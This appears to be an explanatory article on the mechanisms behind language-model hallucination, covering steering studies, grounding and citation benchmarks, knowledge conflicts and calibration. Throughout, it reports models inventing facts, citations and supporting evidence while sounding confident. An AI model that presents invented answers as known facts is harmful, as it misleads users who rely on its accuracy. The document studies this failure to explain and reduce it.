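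Kazei next examined what the signal controls in Qwen. Pushing the network's activity toward refusal made 29 of 30 wrong answers open with typical refusal words, such as "As of". But only nine of those replies declined to answer, and most of the others still gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with the same words, without changing the internal activity, also produced refusals about a third of the time.

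When Kazei pushed the model away from refusal, 77 per cent of refusals became wrong answers. Very few became correct, so refusing had not been preventing the model from recalling facts. Of the answers that were originally correct, 93 per cent stayed correct when pushed away from refusal. When Kazei pushed them strongly toward refusal, every reply opened like a refusal, but 53 per cent still gave the right fact.

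So steering changed how the reply opened, but not which facts the model had stored. Because the model produces one token at a time, the opening words make some continuations more likely, but they can't supply a missing fact or erase a stored one.

All 147 of Qwen's refusals came on questions about events after the cutoff, and they often opened by mentioning its "knowledge cutoff in 2023". Qwen got 156 of the earlier questions wrong but never declined one, however obscure. A recent date didn't always lead to a refusal, since Qwen also gave 246 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions. On post-cutoff questions alone, the probe still beat the text classifiers by 9.6 points.

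Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default unless something prompts it to refuse, whereas Haiku and Gemma decline by default and answer only when something is familiar. A search of 32,768 features in Qwen found one closely tied to the openings of refusals but none that marked invention. This suggests that when Qwen lacks a fact, it invents one through its ordinary answering process. The search could have missed a feature that marks invention, though, because the features accounted for only about half of the variation in the network's activity.

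Kazei did not systematically check the reference answers in ConfabQA, and a later automated audit flagged 22 of 400 post-cutoff questions for wrong answers or false premises. Such mistakes can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong, but they matter less for the findings about steering because they can't turn a wrong answer into a refusal.

Other tests also find large differences between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise particular people. When asked about a little-known person, some models often replied that they didn't know the person, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. A circuit found in one assistant is therefore a poor guide to how another will respond to an unfamiliar name. Much of the difference probably comes from how developers train models to refuse, which a later section covers.

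### Whether "switch" is the right word

Researchers can make a model decline to answer or invent an answer by changing a single feature. This does not show that the feature controls that choice in normal use, because a large artificial change may have effects that the feature never has otherwise. Similarly, pouring water on a smoke alarm may well set it off, but that does not show that the alarm normally detects water.

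Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this objection on Ferrando and colleagues' features in Gemma. They first repeated the published steering, which raised refusals on questions about unknown subjects from 33 to 79 per cent. That steering adds a change about twice the size of the network's normal activity at that point. When they then set the unknown-name feature, at the name itself, to a value near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. A value far outside the natural range raised them by 12 points.

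In another test, Che and Li copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown subject into a matching question about a known one. This reproduced only about 12 per cent of the normal difference in refusals between the two, again within the margin of error. The known-name feature did no better at explaining recall. Models answered questions about a video game more accurately when the question called it "Battlefield Play4Free" rather than "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs, using the more common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the network's activity at the name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

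Single features may be too narrow a description. Che and Li also took the average difference in activity between known and unknown names, which combines everything that separates the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name an unknown name's value on this measure produced 89 per cent of the normal difference in refusals. Doing the reverse to unknown names removed only 7 per cent of it. In Gemma the corresponding figures were 27 and 61 per cent. One explanation for Llama's result is that several parts of the network carry the same information, so adding it in one place is enough to cause a refusal but removing it from one place doesn't prevent one.

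Detecting an unknown name and declining to answer also seem to be separate steps. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real places and obviously invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe distinguished the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onward. But when the researchers steered the model along the direction of the average difference between the groups, it invented more. The direction associated with refusal words was almost perpendicular to their main detection direction, at about 83 degrees. That angle is weak evidence, because the researchers found similar angles for behaviour that is easy to steer. The failed steering is harder to explain if a single direction controls both detection and refusal.

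The familiarity signal also comes in degrees. Galeone and colleagues could separate obscure real names from common ones almost as well as made-up names from real ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied this with the names of 1,200 Polish people and places, grouped by Wikipedia page views, and 240 made-up names. Probes distinguished the real names from the made-up ones in all four model families tested.

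In models trained heavily on Polish text, the probe's familiarity score also tended to rise with page views. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. One base model's correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 after further training on Polish, which is good evidence that the score reflects what a model was trained on.

The models differed much more in how they responded to this signal. Only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer. Steering the model one way raised its refusals on well-known names from 24 to 100 per cent, and steering it the other way cut its refusals on unknown names from 73 per cent to zero. Qwen3-14B could also distinguish real names from made-up ones, but it answered confidently anyway. Even for the most-viewed tenth of subjects, only 16 per cent of its answers were correct.

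Gemma shows some evidence of a familiarity threshold. The few well-known athletes it declined to answer questions about were mostly those with the lowest familiarity scores. Among obscure and made-up athletes, however, the score hardly predicted which questions it would decline, so something else must influence whether it answers once familiarity is low.

A gradual signal can still produce an abrupt change in behaviour, because a reply has to begin with one token or another. Suppose the only likely openings are an apology and an answer. The network gives each a score, and if the apology's score is higher by d, its probability is

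1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The model apologises about 95 per cent of the time when d is 3, half the time when d is 0, and about 5 per cent of the time when d is −3. A modest rise in familiarity could therefore take the model from almost always refusing to almost always answering, even if no component is simply on or off.

"Competing pathways" therefore seems a better description than "switch". Some influences raise the score of a refusal and others raise the score of an answer. Familiarity, the chat format, a recent date and whatever the developers rewarded all affect the balance. Models like Qwen3-14B appear to have only a weak pathway toward refusal, at least for the questions in these tests. Once a model starts to answer, the change from recall to guessing is gradual. It may give a well-known fact a probability near 1 and a half-learned fact a smaller one. If it has learned nothing about the subject,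 it can only spread its probability over answers that usually fit such a question.

None of these 2026 studies of internal activity used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The balance between the pathways could be quite different in today's leading models, which are much better at recall and have had more post-training.

### What fills the gap

When a model lacks a fact, its simplest fallback is a typical value. Zucchet and colleagues' small transformer first learned which degree subjects were possible, and only much later which subject each person had studied. For an unknown person, the model has only the first kind of knowledge, which is enough to complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a sport instead of a city.

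How often a guess is right depends on the question. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) observes that models do well on properties with few possible values, such as nationality or language, but badly on values that belong to a single subject and on many numbers. A name and a little context may be enough to guess someone's nationality, but they give almost no information about a birthday. The paper also points out that a model has to predict some value even when none exists, such as the name of a spouse for someone who never married.

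Invented answers can look well informed. Kazei initially included sports questions in ConfabQA but dropped them after Qwen3-1.7B got none of 26 right, giving 23 wrong answers and three refusals. Asked who won baseball's World Series in 2009, the model answered that the St. Louis Cardinals had defeated the New York Yankees, but the Yankees won that year. For 2023, it answered that the Los Angeles Dodgers had beaten the Chicago Cubs in seven games, but the Texas Rangers won. Each part of the 2023 answer was typical of a World Series result, but the model had not checked that the parts fitted together. The Dodgers and the Cubs play in the same league, so they could not have met in the World Series.

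A model can also fall back on a better-known answer related to the correct one. The ImageNet paper that Haiku credited to Karpathy is one of the most famous in his field. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) describes a related process in which one part of a question overrides another. Suppose someone asks for a country's second-largest airport, and nearly everything written about that country's airports concerns the largest. The model may respond to "airport" and the country's name but not to "second-largest", and name the largest airport. This can happen even if every sentence in the training text is true.

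Zhang and colleagues found that such errors became more common as the imbalance between the popular and unpopular conditions grew, and as the description of the popular one got longer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the dominant knowledge's relative popularity, of its relative length and of the model's size.

The last of these is surprising, because larger models generally recall more facts. The two findings could both hold if a larger model stores more rare facts overall but also applies a dominant pattern more strongly when a common fact and a rare one compete. Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as over-generalisation from the dominant pattern, which would fit this explanation, but their interpretation doesn't establish that larger models generalise too much outside such tests.

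A strong association can override a fact the model can recall. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. In their illustration, a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The phrase "special relativity" is strongly associated with Einstein, even though the sentence rules him out.

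The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each of the two scientists, which let them estimate how many errors came from missing knowledge.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both separate answers were right | Share of all wrong choices made despite two right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
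| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. In most of these settings, more than half of the wrong choices came from models that had correctly stated the relevant facts when asked about them separately. More reasoning helped Claude a great deal, perhaps because it let the model recall each fact before choosing.

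Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training text override rarer ones, but they could not check this because they had no access to the companies' training data. They tested a simpler version, in which models pick the more famous scientist, and the results contradicted it. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61 per cent of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2 per cent when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5 per cent otherwise.

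This doesn't contradict the work on overshadowing, which compares how common particular pieces of knowledge are rather than how famous the names are. The model has also learned many facts about a famous scientist, including facts that rule the scientist out. A strong link between a name and a particular award, institution or discovery seems to mislead the models.

The scientist questions required the model to choose between two names, so they show how a wrong association can determine the answer, but they don't measure how often models make things up when a fact is missing. Similar competition between associations probably shapes the answers models invent for open-ended questions. If a model cannot recall any of Karpathy's papers, it still associates the words "Karpathy" and "paper" with deep learning, so it is much more likely to answer with a famous deep-learning title than an equally famous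 title from biology.

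## Why answers are more accurate when the source text is supplied

If the prompt contains the answer, the model can copy it instead of recalling it. A model asked for an electrician's birthday will probably invent a date, but it will probably give the right one if the user first pastes in the electrician's obituary. Even with the source supplied, models add claims that it doesn't support, and they can copy its mistakes.

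### Copying from the prompt

Pretraining rewards copying in almost every document. A page about an electrician is likely to repeat the electrician's name, employer and home town, and the model can lower its loss by predicting these words from their earlier appearance on the page. Learning to copy helps with every page that repeats anything, so it lowers the total loss far more than learning the electrician's birthday, which helps with only that page. If copying saves 5 bits on one token in every 50, it saves 100 billion bits over a trillion tokens. This is more than a million times what the model saves by learning a birthday that appears 10,000 times.

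Attention can do this copying. When the model reaches the end of a question about someone's birthday, attention can find the words "was born on" in the obituary and copy the date that follows. This should work for an unknown electrician as well as for Einstein, since the date comes from the obituary and not from the model's parameters.

A simplified calculation shows how much one paragraph can change the probabilities. The network gives each possible answer a score, raises e to that score, and divides by the total to get a probability. If the model has no information about the birthday, all 365 dates have the same score and a probability of about 0.3 per cent each. Now suppose the prompt includes the sentence "She was born on 14 March", and that copying adds 10 to the score of that date. Its probability becomes

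e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 364) = 98.4 per cent.

The figure of 10 is only an illustration, but it shows that the model can go from guessing to near certainty without any change in its parameters.

The best evidence that reading doesn't depend on stored facts comes from models that store very few. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the names in the training text with placeholders so that the models couldn't learn facts about particular people and places. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a knowledgeless model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 1.8 per cent of the questions correctly without the passage, compared with 33.4 per cent for a standard model of the same size. With the passage, the knowledgeless model scored 59.8 per cent and the standard model 55.9 per cent.

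### Error rates with a supplied document

Larger models also seem to read and recall with partly separate abilities. The FACTS benchmarks, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, test the same models in several ways:

- FACTS Grounding supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer, such as a summary, based only on that document. Two other models judge the answer. It fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt, or if the answer is too vague to meet the request.
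- FACTS Parametric asks short factual questions "closed-book", meaning that the model must answer from its parameters alone.
- FACTS Search lets the model use a search engine to answer harder questions, many of which take several steps.

| Model | Supplied document | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
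| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

All 15 models in the full comparison scored higher with search than from memory alone, and 11 also scored higher with a supplied document. GPT-5 mini could recall very little but was fairly good at answering from a document, while o3 was much better at recall than at keeping to a document.

These scores are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty. Cheng and colleagues kept a closed-book question only if five open models had all failed it. The grounding test is strict in another way, because a long answer fails if any one of its claims is unsupported. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 98 per cent chance of being supported, the whole answer will pass only 67 per cent of the time. A score of 69 per cent is therefore compatible with a low error rate per claim.

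The judges also make a lot of mistakes. On 320 answers checked by human raters, GPT-5 rejected 27 per cent of those the raters accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other judge, accepted about half of those they rejected. So small differences between models on this test probably mean little.

Newer models have improved only slightly on these results. By March 2026 the best grounding score was 76.2 per cent, for GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best closed-book score, 78.9 per cent, and the best search score, 85.6 per cent.

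Summaries tend to have lower error rates. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard for which models summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara tells the models not to draw inferences or use their own knowledge, so a true statement that isn't in the article should count as an error. Its detection software scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals don't count as errors.

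When Vectara launched the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. One possible reason is that models trained to reason are more likely to add their own conclusions, which the instructions forbid. Error rates were higher for long and technical articles.

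Vectara sells the detection software that does the scoring, so it has an interest in the result. Its own researchers acknowledge that such detectors have limitations. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, they introduce a different judge that works from examples of hallucinations labelled by people. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt.)

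### What search does for citations

Users often don't have the right document and rely on the model to find it. Search greatly reduces invented citations, but a correctly cited source may still not support the claim.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model played the user and asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three turns. The model under test had instructions to cite sources for its factual claims.

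To limit costs, the researchers scored 100 conversations in each of the three subjects that required citations. They took up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 per model and subject. A judge model looked up each cited source, reading the full text where it could, including PDFs. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or didn't exist, or if the source didn't support the claim. For programming, the judge checked each answer as a whole for packages, functions and settings that don't exist. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97 per cent of references and 88 per cent of verdicts about content.

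The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
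| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped a lot on research and medical questions. It didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Claude on programming, where the rates rose slightly.

On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference from 38.6 to 7 per cent, and the share that the source didn't support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. These categories overlap, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Among claims without faulty references, the figures imply that search cut the unsupported share from 74 to 24 per cent for Claude, but only from 66 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.2.

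A model once cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text, so models have probably learned more titles than details. Search can also return a title without the details, because many papers are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that finds only the title can copy the reference but has to recall or invent the rest. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, which may also explain why Claude improved more.

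Copying can also spread errors. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. By then the invented reference was part of the prompt, so the model could copy it as it would a real one. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

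More reasoning didn't reliably reduce hallucinations. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4 per cent with no reasoning, 28.8 per cent with a little, 33.5 per cent with a medium amount and 25.7 per cent with a lot. Claude's was about 45 per cent at every level. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

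These rates are much higher than most users would see on simple questions. Fan and colleagues note that a reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search answers 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly. HalluHard is designed to require detailed, cited answers on specialised subjects, and half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

### Obscure subjects and made-up ones

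A model that can search also has to recognise when it needs to. Fan and colleagues tested how well models recognise what they don't know, using 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers the researchers had made up. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

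The models declined to answer more often when the subject was made up, and invented more when it was real but obscure. Haiku similarly invented a paper for Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure subject is often mentioned somewhere in the training text, whereas a made-up one is not. Those mentions may lead a model to guess without giving it enough information to guess correctly.

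Tests that use only made-up names overstate how well models recognise their own ignorance. If a model decides whether to search by how familiar a subject seems, it may answer from memory on the obscure subjects where a search would help most.

Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the model. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with reasoning, especially on obscure subjects, but Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models.

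### Text that lacks the answer

Researchers call the supplied text "sufficient context" if it contains enough information to answer the question. A search may instead return a page that lacks the answer but contains other details of the same kind. A funeral notice, for example, might give the date of the service but not the date of birth. A model asked for the date of birth could copy the date of the service, guess another date, recall the right one from its parameters or respond that the notice doesn't give it.

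Cohen and colleagues measured how missing evidence affects small models. Their standard 1.7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 86.1 when the retrieved passages included the answer and 54.3 when they didn't.

The best recent models rarely invent evidence that a supplied document lacks, at least in one kind of test. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* used 204 questions to test whether models make up evidence for a metric that the target document doesn't contain. The prompts had long texts at the beginning, middle and end. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 per cent, GLM-5.1 87.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5, which ran as an agent, scored 100 per cent.

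These scores don't measure how often the models find a metric that is in the document, so a model that declined to answer too readily would also score well.

### Text that contradicts memory

The supplied text can also be wrong, or it can be right and contradict outdated information in the model's parameters. The earlier calculation suggests that when copying and recall favour different answers, the more probable answer is the one whose score is raised more. Suppose copying again adds 10 to the score of the date in the document, while recall adds 6 to the score of a different date. The document's date then has a probability of about 97 per cent. If the model has learned the other date so well that recall adds 12, the document's date has a probability of 12 per cent and the other date 88 per cent.

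Real models roughly follow this pattern. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports that models tend to keep to what they learned about famous subjects but accept a document's version for obscure ones. The same researcher found earlier that Wikipedia page views predict whether a model will follow what it learned or the document.

The new study used 200 questions, half about very popular subjects and half about very obscure ones. Each came with a plausible false answer, called a distractor. For instance, a prompt might contain a question about who directed a film, the model's own earlier answer, and a statement that a source lists a different director. Jeripity Venkata tested eight models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning.

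Instructions had a strong effect. When instructed to answer only from the document, models gave the distractor 97.8 per cent of the time on average, even for famous subjects. A user summarising a contract wants the model to keep to the document, but a model following such an instruction will usually repeat the document's mistakes.

Some models also made up support for the false answer. One document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama 4 Maverick responded that there was indeed a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, although no such village exists. It also said there was a platform game called "Load", which it seems to have made up too.

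An automatic detector flagged 15.2 per cent of the Llama answers that followed the distractor for claiming independent knowledge of it. The rates for the other models ranged from 3.6 to 6.2 per cent. A manual check found that about 40 per cent of the flagged answers were false alarms, so these figures are upper limits. Llama's corrected rate is about 9 per cent. Even so, the study shows that supplied text can lead models to invent facts as well as prevent them from doing so.

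It can also be hard to tell which source a model relied on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, and given a document that called him a politician. It accepted this claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Both times, its written reasoning included that Seki was an astronomer, helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Across 71 such pairs of opposite answers, the reasoning was almost as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same.

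### Training models to store fewer facts

Giving a model fewer facts to memorise can reduce conflicts between its memory and the source text. Cohen and colleagues used name-recognition software to replace each name in the training text with a label such as "PERSON184", leaving dates and numbers unchanged. A label stays the same throughout a document but has no fixed meaning across documents. To predict the text that follows a label, the model has to use the rest of the document, so it learns to rely on the text it is given and has difficulty memorising facts about people. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and source text with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

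The researchers trained standard and knowledgeless models of the same design on the same amount of text, then fine-tuned both on each benchmark. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain factual questions, while FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a claim is true. In one test, a keyword search retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question.

| Benchmark | Standard model's score | Knowledgeless model's score | Standard model's abstentions | Knowledgeless model's abstentions |
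|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The knowledgeless model scored about a quarter higher than the standard model on Natural Questions, a fifth higher on TriviaQA and 6 per cent higher on FEVER. It also did better when the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, with an F1 score of 62.7 compared with 54.3. When searching was optional, the knowledgeless model searched for 56 per cent of Natural Questions and the standard model for 41 per cent. Unsupported answers fell from 21.5 to 13.2 per cent.

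The labels may account for part of this advantage. They mark every name in a passage as a person, place or organisation, which narrows the possible answers to a question that begins with "who". When Cohen and colleagues left the real names in, the knowledgeless model's score on FEVER with the evidence supplied dropped from 93.8 to 89.6 per cent. Their standard models scored only 82.7 to 87.5 per cent, so the labels probably don't explain the whole difference on that test.

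The drawback is that these models can answer almost nothing without a source. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model may do better when search fails or finds only poor material. It is also hard to get the same effect by training a standard model further. When the researchers continued training one on text without names, its average closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 per cent, while a model trained that way from the start scored 2.9 per cent.

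It is also unclear whether the method would work for a leading model. The largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the longest training run used 20 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions. The name-recognition software missed 10 to 13 per cent of names, and a much longer training run would give a model more chances to learn facts from the names it missed.

Developers could also replace only some of the recognised names. Replacing half of them lowered the average closed-book score from 34.1 to 20.9 per cent, and replacing three-quarters lowered it to 9 per cent. Accuracy with supplied text rose as more names were replaced, but replacing half raised it only slightly, despite the large loss of recall.

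## Why invented answers sound as sure as recalled ones

A chatbot with no information about an electrician's birthday may reply "She was born on 15 June". It could give the same reply if it had learned the date from an obituary. The model may have given 364 other dates the same probability, but sampling picks one and the reader doesn't see the others.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

People use "confidence" to mean the probability the network assigns to each word, the probability that a claim is true, or the certainty that the wording conveys. These can differ greatly within one sentence.

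Suppose the model gives the words "She", "was", "born" and "on" probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98, and then gives "15 June", counted here as one word for simplicity, a probability of 1/365. The average over the five words is 76 per cent because the first four are easy to predict, but the chance that the birthday is right is about 0.3 per cent.

Conversely, a reply can have a low probability even when the model has learned the fact well. If someone asks where Einstein was born, the model might reply "Ulm", "He was born in Ulm" or "Ulm, in southern Germany". If it spreads its probability evenly over ten such replies, each has a probability of only 10 per cent, although the probability that it names Ulm is 100 per cent.

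Readers can't see either of these probabilities, so they have to judge confidence from the wording. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. A sentence that began "I'm positive that" averaged 90, and one with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55. The plain statement that a first meeting "happened in South Carolina" averaged 78, although it contains no word about certainty. An invented birthday stated in the same plain style would presumably sound about as sure.

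### Why models state things flatly

Writers of reference works tend to leave out what they don't know, so their text contains few admissions of ignorance. People admit ignorance elsewhere, such as on forums, but their admissions depend on what they themselves know, so learning to predict them doesn't teach a model to hedge about facts missing from its own parameters.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested whether pretraining alone leads a model to hedge about unfamiliar topics. They trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, then gave it short descriptions of real and made-up historical events. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, averaged 31 for the real events and 75 for the made-up ones, so its probabilities did reflect the difference.

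The text the model wrote showed no doubt. In one made-up opening, the explorer Zhang Qian returned from India and presented the art of flight. The model continued that the emperor was greatly pleased and gave Zhang rewards and a title.

When asked questions, the model used phrases of ignorance more often for familiar topics (8.3 per cent of samples) than for unfamiliar ones (3.5 per cent). It had apparently learned such phrases as a courtesy from the classical texts, where ministers often begin with "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail. The difference comes from seven saved copies of a single training run, so Chen and colleagues call it suggestive.

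They also tested models that other developers had trained. Four GPT-2 models, which learned from English web text, hedged in about 4 per cent of samples whether or not the topic was familiar. Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and a web crawl, hedged in less than 1 per cent. All these models are tiny by current standards, the Japanese test had only ten questions, and counting set phrases is a crude way to measure hedging. Still, none of the eight models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar topics.

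### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

Post-training could teach models to hedge where they are likely to be wrong, but it has often discouraged hedging in general. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to state their confidence in their answers. The base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained on human preferences did the reverse.

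The researchers then looked for the cause in public preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected replies and 4.47 per cent of preferred ones. When one reply was hedged and the other plain, raters chose the hedged one 9 per cent less often. They seem to have disliked expressions of doubt without favouring expressions of certainty, since phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected replies.

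These differences are small, and the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this second problem in *One Bias After Another* by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. They tested five reward models, which learn from preference data to score replies during post-training. An ideal reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

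All five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to a wrong answer that was hedged. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 per cent. One of the five was the older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but the others included the top scorer on a current benchmark, so the bias has persisted through several years of improvement.

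Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' bias against hedged answers by removing the direction in each model's activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones. The models then favoured plain answers on questions where they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers where they couldn't. They apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had masked.

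Instruction tuning may add to the effect. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found more assurances than hedges in three of four public collections of sample instructions and responses, although many of the expressions were ambiguous. Grading that gives no credit for abstention also adds to the effect, as the next section explains.

### Calibration before and after post-training

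A model's internal probabilities can be much more informative than its wording. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, as summarized by Müller, Steiger and colleagues in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). OpenAI's chart showed that post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less calibrated. Ulmer and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues observed the same decline in 2023, but found that the percentages models stated in words became better calibrated.

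One plausible reason for the decline is that post-training and pretraining reward different things. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and each is right that often. These probabilities minimise the pretraining loss. But if the model samples its answers in these proportions, it is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. It would be right 60 per cent of the time if it always gave the likelier answer. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the likelier answer's probability toward 100 per cent, although that answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Developers often limit how far post-training can move the probabilities, so a real model may stop well short of 100 per cent.

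### Semantic entropy

Sampling several answers to the same question can expose invented facts. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues introduced a measure for this called semantic entropy. It groups the answers by meaning and then measures how much they vary, as Müller and colleagues explain.

Imagine asking a model ten times in which town an electrician was born. The ten replies all have different wording, but four name Leeds, three Hull, two York and one Bradford. The semantic entropy is calculated from each town's share of the replies:

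−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.85 bits.

If ten replies about Einstein's birthplace also have different wording but all name Ulm, they form a single group, and the semantic entropy is zero. Without the grouping, both questions would have the same entropy, 3.32 bits (log₂ 10), because each produced ten differently worded replies. A second model can do the grouping by checking whether two replies imply each other.

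A model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Each answer forms its own group, so the entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three samples. Someone who saw only "15 June" would have had no sign that the model's answers disagreed.

Calculating semantic entropy doesn't require knowing the right answer, which makes it practical for questions without a reference source. But it measures only inconsistency, so it can miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If all ten replies named Leeds but the electrician came from Hull, the entropy would be zero, as it was for Ulm.

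### Inventions that don't vary

A model can give the same wrong answer every time if one association is much stronger than the rest. This may have happened with the physicists whom models confused with one another. Post-training can have a similar effect by concentrating probability on one answer.

Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on the stubborn errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. An error counted as stubborn if the model was confident and no rephrasing of the question corrected it, though the wrong answer itself sometimes changed. The detectors missed 34 per cent of these errors.

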